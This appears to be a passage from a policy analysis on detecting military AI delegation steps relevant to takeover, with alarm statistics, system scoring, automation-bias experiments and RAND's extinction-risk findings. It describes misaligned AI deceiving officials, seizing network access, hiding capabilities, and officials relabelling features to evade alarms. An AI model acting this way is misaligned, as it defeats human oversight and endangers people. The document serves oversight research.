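If the three features are independent within each group of steps, takeover-relevant and routine, a watcher can multiply their rates. All three then appear in 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.7 = 50% of takeover-relevant steps and 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.02 = 0.12% of routine ones. None appears in 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.6% of takeover-relevant steps and 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.98 = 55% of routine ones, so an alarm triggered by any one feature goes off for 99% of takeover-relevant steps and 45% of routine ones.

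| The alarm goes off if a step has | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | False alarms per 1,000 steps | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three features | 50% | 0.12% | 1 | 46% |
| Tasking power and at least one other | 69% | 0.9% | 9 | 14% |
| Tasking power | 70% | 2% | 20 | 7% |
| Any two features | 90% | 6.8% | 67 | 2.6% |
| Any one feature | 99% | 45% | 450 | 0.4% |

An alarm that requires all three features is right nearly half the times it goes off, but it misses half of the dangerous steps. With an alarm that requires only one, a legislature would have to review about 450 harmless steps to find two dangerous ones. Requiring tasking power and at least one other feature is a good compromise because it produces almost as many hits as tasking power alone and fewer than half the false alarms.

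Counting features treats them as equally informative, which they are not. It also ignores the evidence from missing features. A lack of tasking power multiplies the odds of danger by 0.3 ÷ 0.98, or about 0.31, so a step with only the other two features has a combined likelihood ratio of 3.7. A step that lacks only standing authority has a ratio of 26, and a step with all three features has a ratio of 420. In the earlier cost example, a ratio of 5 justified asking for the terms of an authority, 25 an inquiry and 250 a suspension. The first step would therefore justify none of these responses, the second would have just enough for an inquiry, and the third would justify a suspension.

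A watcher who acts only on steps with all three features could still keep a list of steps with exactly two. About 67 of every 1,000 steps would be on that list, and they include 80% of the dangerous steps that the three-feature alarm misses. Checking the list would take far less work than checking every step.

The Pentagon's senior review of autonomous weapons resembles an all-features alarm, because only weapons that combine certain characteristics, chiefly a high degree of autonomy and the potential to kill, need it. Breaking Defense reported a statement that no program had yet had to go through the review, though later comments from the Pentagon were more ambiguous. Outsiders could not tell whether no program had the combination or officials had waived the review for those that did.

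### Features that come together

The features are unlikely to be independent. An office that subscribes to a commercial AI model usually keeps using it until someone cancels, so general-purpose models and standing authority will often appear together in harmless software. Suppose they occur together in 15% of routine steps instead of 6%, while each is as common as before. Their joint likelihood ratio falls from 12 (72% ÷ 6%) to 4.8 (72% ÷ 15%). A watcher who still multiplied the separate ratios, 4 and 3, would overstate the evidence by a factor of 2.5.

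The share of correct alarms for steps with all three features would then fall from 46% to 25%. Their likelihood ratio would drop to 168, which in the cost example still justifies requiring an independent cutoff but no longer a suspension. The alarm that needs only one feature would improve slightly. Its false-alarm rate would fall from 45% to 36% because the harmless features would occur together in the same steps more often.

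Overlap with tasking power would cause more false alarms. Software that coordinates other systems tends to run for a long time, and more of it may use general-purpose models in the future. If half of the routine steps with tasking power had both other features, the strict alarm's false-alarm rate would rise to 1%, and only 9% of its alarms would be correct.

Watchers can measure this overlap from routine steps alone, without any confirmed dangerous cases, but they need many steps. Among 1,000 routine steps, about one would have all three features if the features were independent, three in the 15% example, and ten if half of the steps with tasking power also had the other two features. A sample of that size could usually distinguish a rate of one in 1,000 from ten in 1,000, but not from three in 1,000.

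### Scoring real systems

The table covers nine real systems, scored from public accounts, with Gospel and Lavender sharing a row. Three of the nine are decision-support systems described in *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026). Israel's Gospel and Lavender recommend targets, and Ukraine's Delta combines battlefield sensor data and offers recommendations. "Absent" under tasking power means that the public accounts describe no such power.

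| System | Standing authority | General-purpose model | Power to task other systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phalanx gun, automatic mode | Present | Absent | Absent |
| Harpy drone, one sortie | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Soviet Perimeter system, once activated | Present | Absent | Absent (officers decided on the launch) |
| Gospel and Lavender | Unknown | Absent | Absent |
| Delta | Unknown | Unknown | Absent |
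| Maven with Claude | Unknown | Present | Absent |
| GenAI.mil agents | Unknown | Present | Absent |
| The Pentagon's Agent Network | Present, for scanning | Unknown, but likely | Unknown |

None of these systems is publicly known to have all three features, although the hypothetical regional planner would. An alarm that required all three would have missed Perimeter, which a watcher in the 1980s would have been right to worry about. If it required only one, it would go off for Phalanx and office assistants.

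When a feature is unknown, it is better to leave it unscored and ask for the fact that would change the likelihood ratio most, because scoring every unknown as absent gives governments a reason to keep secrets, while scoring every unknown as present flags every secret program. In the illustrative example with independent features, a watcher who knows that a step has standing authority and a general-purpose model has a likelihood ratio of 12. Learning whether the step also has tasking power would raise the ratio to 420 or cut it to 3.7. A watcher writing to the Pentagon about the Agent Network should therefore ask first whether its agents can send instructions that other systems carry out.

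### Human approval that becomes a formality

A system may score "absent" on tasking power only because a person approves each instruction. If that person approves nearly everything, the system still has much of that power. Automation bias is the tendency to rely on automated advice more than its accuracy justifies. Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to reject good advice because a machine gave it.

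Kahn and her coauthors tested both on 236 US Army cadets at West Point. The cadets had seven or ten seconds to judge whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile by the shape of its wings and tail. In most rounds they then received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The comparison group was 702 university-educated people aged 25 or under from nine countries, who had done the same task in 2022.

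On the easier aircraft, which a careful look was enough to identify, cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of all trials, including those where the advice was right, and the comparison group did so in 9.0%. Kahn and colleagues estimate that cadets had about an 8% chance of following advice when it was wrong, and the comparison group about 18%. Both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials, though some people may simply have been confident in their first answer.

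These results are evidence against the fear that officers will approve whatever a machine suggests. But a cadet could check the aircraft by eye, whereas an officer may have no quick way to check a target that software found in classified data. The experiment also didn't test errors of omission, in which people fail to act because the system gave no warning. Such errors may matter more for takeover, since a misaligned system could mislead people by leaving things out.

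Cadets changed their answers almost twice as often when the advice supposedly came from a well-tested source (8.5% of the time) as when it came from one still in testing (4.6%). That is sensible, but it means people will resist a system less if it has a good record. Kahn and colleagues also cite a review that found more automation bias with consistently accurate systems than with ones whose accuracy varied. A misaligned system waiting for an opportunity might have an excellent record until one arose.

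Knowing a little about AI may also make people rely on it more. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) gave the aircraft task to 9,000 adults in nine countries. The estimated chance of switching answers after AI advice was 20% for people with the least background in AI, peaked at 25% for those with more, and fell to 16% for those with the most. Some of the advice was correct, so people who switched more often did not always do worse.

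Other estimates are much higher. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat (2026) write in *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement* that people in high-stakes settings accept automated recommendations 60 to 80% of the time, even when the recommendations are clearly wrong. They took that figure from earlier research rather than measuring it themselves, so it supports claims about officers less strongly than the cadet experiment does.

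Deference can also come from orders and habits. In 2003, failures in the Patriot missile system contributed to two accidents that killed three people. Horowitz and Kahn say an established practice of defaulting to the automated settings helped cause the accidents. In such cases, an army's procedures have in effect delegated the decision to the system, and training individuals to be more skeptical might change little.

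Frequent agreement with a machine is not necessarily a bad sign. According to Kahn and colleagues, the Aegis system on the USS Vincennes correctly identified the Iranian airliner in 1988, but the crew rejected the identification. Planting some wrong suggestions and counting how many the officers catch is a better test than counting agreements.

Deference is most dangerous when officers approve changes to the system's own permissions, because one mistake can have lasting effects. If a system proposed ten harmful changes and officers had an independent 8% chance of approving each, at least one would pass 57% of the time. At 18%, that would rise to 86%. Real officers would probably grow suspicious after rejecting a few, so these figures are likely too high. Deference to ordinary orders would matter less, because most of it would end once people learned that the system was misaligned.

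### Dependence without a grant of authority

A system can also gain power without anyone granting it a new permission. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes authority passing to AI through "a series of small, apparently sensible decisions". It begins with AI writing emails and handling office work. Organizations that use it speed up, so their rivals need more AI to keep pace, and the systems move on to running departments and supply chains. People lose the skills to take the work back, and switching the systems off becomes too expensive. Armed forces keep them because a force without them would be outmatched.

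*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues more broadly that economies, cultures and states serve people's interests partly because they need people's work. A government that drew most of its taxes from AI profits, for instance, would have less reason to represent its citizens. The paper argues that humanity could lose its influence permanently "without any coordinated power-seeking" by AI. It also predicts that employers will stop investing in human skills before machines can fully replace them. An army that expected software to take over planning might similarly train fewer planners.

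This process can happen without a misaligned AI seizing control, so much of it is outside what a takeover alarm is meant to detect. But a step that was routine when staff could still do the work themselves may become relevant to takeover five years later, when they no longer can. A watcher would then have no new step to score.

Both works offer arguments about incentives but little measurement of how fast armed forces become dependent on AI. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, points out that such scenarios assume uninterrupted progress in AI. A war, a budget cut or a serious failure could interrupt military adoption and give people time to rebuild their skills.

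The dependence could be large, judging by staff numbers. Before 2026, twenty people using Maven in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps performed about as well as a targeting cell in the Iraq war that had needed more than 2,000, according to a study that Kahn and colleagues cite. If the corps stopped trusting the software, those twenty people presumably could not do the same work by hand.

A watcher can partly correct for slow change by rescoring each system on a fixed date, even if nothing seems to have changed. Forces could also hold a yearly exercise without the system and report how much of the work they finished. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat recommend keeping an "analogue fallback", which would make such an exercise possible.

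### Access that nobody granted

An AI might take power that nobody had delegated to it. In 2025 RAND published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, a study of whether AI could cause human extinction. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* lists three ways the study considered in which AI could lead to the use of nuclear weapons:

- A government deliberately puts AI into the chain of nuclear decisions.
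- An AI deceives officials, either with messages about an enemy or with false technical data.
- An AI gains unauthorized control through computer networks at a time when safeguards are weak.

Only a government's decision to put AI into the chain counts as a delegation step, so a watcher who scored every such step perfectly could still miss deception and unauthorized control.

Michael Vermeer, a RAND scientist who worked on the study, describes its results in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* His team hypothesized that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. They concluded that launching all of the world's nuclear warheads, which number more than 12,000, would probably leave survivors. Engineered pathogens were a plausible threat, although a disease that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive. The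 team also found that making a few hundred megatons of very potent greenhouse gases could leave the Earth uninhabitable, and that none of these scenarios could happen by accident.

The team identified four things an AI would need, and watchers could observe some of them better than others:

- An objective to cause extinction. Outsiders cannot see this directly, and tests for scheming give only indirect evidence.
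- Control over key physical systems, such as missile launchers or chemical plants. This is probably the easiest to watch, because an inspector can list the connections.
- The ability to persuade people to help and to hide what it is doing. Developers can test for both, but a model that hides things well might also hide its ability.
- The ability to keep running without people. Watchers could track how far machines can operate and repair power stations and data centers by themselves.

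Vermeer's team concluded that an AI would fail unless it had all four. This helps with prevention, since people would have to block only one. But waiting for all four before raising an alarm would be a serious mistake, because by then it might be too late to act.

A takeover also requires less than extinction does. An AI that controlled people could make them maintain its machines, so it would not need to survive without them. It could gain great power by threatening to use nuclear weapons, even if firing them all would leave survivors. The study's finding about warheads is therefore no reason to treat nuclear delegation as routine.

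Robots widen the range of things an AI could seize. In a separate paper, RAND warns that millions of them may be "a software update away from embodying AI-enabled adversaries", although it expects their benefits to outweigh the risks in most contexts. Detecting a theft of access requires monitoring network logs and intrusion alarms rather than reading contracts and doctrine. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) calls for emergency response protocols for when human oversight fails to constrain a general-purpose AI. These would be useful even if nobody had raised an alarm beforehand.

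### What outsiders cannot see

Much of the evidence about delegation is unpublished. The public cannot read the April 2026 targeting doctrine or the September 2024 edition it replaced, and some earlier editions came out only after freedom of information requests, according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. The deadlines for the Autonomous Warfare Command became known because Vincent reported on an internal memo. Watchers who rely on leaks will see an unrepresentative selection of steps, probably weighted toward those somebody found newsworthy or objectionable. Congress also puts details of secret programs in classified annexes, which most outside researchers cannot read.

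Secrecy reduces the hit rate and can make alarms less reliable. Suppose outsiders can see 80% of routine steps but only 40% of takeover-relevant ones. In the example with independent features, an alarm that needs all three features would then catch 20% of dangerous steps instead of 50%. Only 30% of its alarms would be correct, down from 46%, because dangerous steps would be rarer among the steps outsiders can see.

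Software is hard to observe even when the hardware is not secret. Tan writes that some weapons can already operate fully autonomously but forces field them as semi-autonomous "by doctrine and policy alone". An order or a changed setting could give such a weapon more authority overnight, with no purchase or construction for an outsider to notice. CSIS argues that the important autonomy lies in the software connecting the whole process from finding a target to striking it. A rival state would learn little about that software by counting drones from satellites.

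Practice can also change before the rules do. US forces were using Maven extensively against Iran weeks before the April doctrine appeared. The doctrine says that relying exclusively on AI would require "unambiguous ethical guidelines", but NDTV reports that the doctrine does not supply them. A watcher who waited for a new rule before scoring a step would often be late. Orders, user numbers and accounts from people who work with a system may show a change sooner, though they are easier to misread.

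### Relabelling a known indicator

Officials who know what sets off an alarm can change a system's description without changing what the system does. A company could sell a general-purpose model as a "targeting assistant", which sounds like a single-function product. An office could replace direct tasking with a recommendation that takes effect unless an officer objects within 30 seconds, so that on paper the officer would still make every decision.

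The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* notes that international talks have no agreed definition of a lethal autonomous weapon, which makes relabelling easier. Governments can therefore label similar weapons differently without breaking any common rule. Relabelling may also be innocent, since a program manager may choose whichever accurate description brings the quickest approval.

An alarm that needs all three features is the easiest to avoid, because hiding one feature is enough. If officials relabelled half of the takeover-relevant steps that would have set it off, its hit rate would fall from 50% to 25% and its share of correct alarms from 46% to 30%. An alarm that needs only one feature is harder to avoid, since officials would have to hide every feature the step had. Because officials could hide one of three features, there is reason to keep checking steps that show two,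 even if the three-feature alarm seems accurate.

Watchers can make relabelling harder by defining each feature by its effects. For tasking power, they could ask whether another machine will act on the system's output if the people nearby do nothing. The recommendation with the 30-second limit meets that test. Inspectors could also check a random sample of steps that set off no alarm. Keeping some indicators secret would make evasion harder still, but then outsiders could not judge whether the watcher applied them fairly.

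### Disclosures that improve detection

Better information can reduce false alarms even if the watcher's threshold stays the same. Suppose a watcher raises the alarm at a likelihood ratio of 10 or more, which is the best threshold at a base rate of 2 in 1,000 if a miss is 50 times as bad as a false alarm. A watcher who can see only whether a step has standing authority and general-purpose models will raise the alarm when it has both. With the independent rates, this gives a hit rate of 72% and about 60 false alarms per 1,000 steps.

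If the force then discloses which systems can task others, the same threshold flags steps with tasking power and at least one other feature. The hit rate falls slightly to 69%, but false alarms drop from 60 to 9. The combined harm from misses and false alarms falls from the equivalent of 88 false alarms to 40.

Several other disclosures would help with the misses described above:

- the end date of each authority, and how many renewals officials have refused or narrowed
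- which systems share an underlying model
- how many planted errors officers caught when they reviewed the system's suggestions
- the date and result of the last exercise without the system, and of the last test of its cutoff
- how many weapons have gone through the senior review, and how many received waivers

Some proposed rules would create parts of this record. The Senate committee's draft, as Arms Control Today describes it, would require systems to give their controllers adequate monitoring data and keep records of target selection. The *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026*, a Senate bill from Senators Coons and Reed, would set requirements for reviewing and verifying "artificial intelligence capabilities" as well as autonomous weapons. That wording might cover planning software that officials do not consider a weapon. But records that stay inside the department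 would improve only the department's own monitoring.

Publishing everything would help enemies, who could use the details of a cutoff to disable a system in battle. The military could give those details to cleared inspectors or congressional staff and publish only totals and test dates. Disclosure should also be mandatory and use a common form. If it were voluntary, program offices with reassuring answers would be the most likely to reply, and a watcher could not tell whether the others were hiding a danger, protecting a legitimate secret or short of staff.
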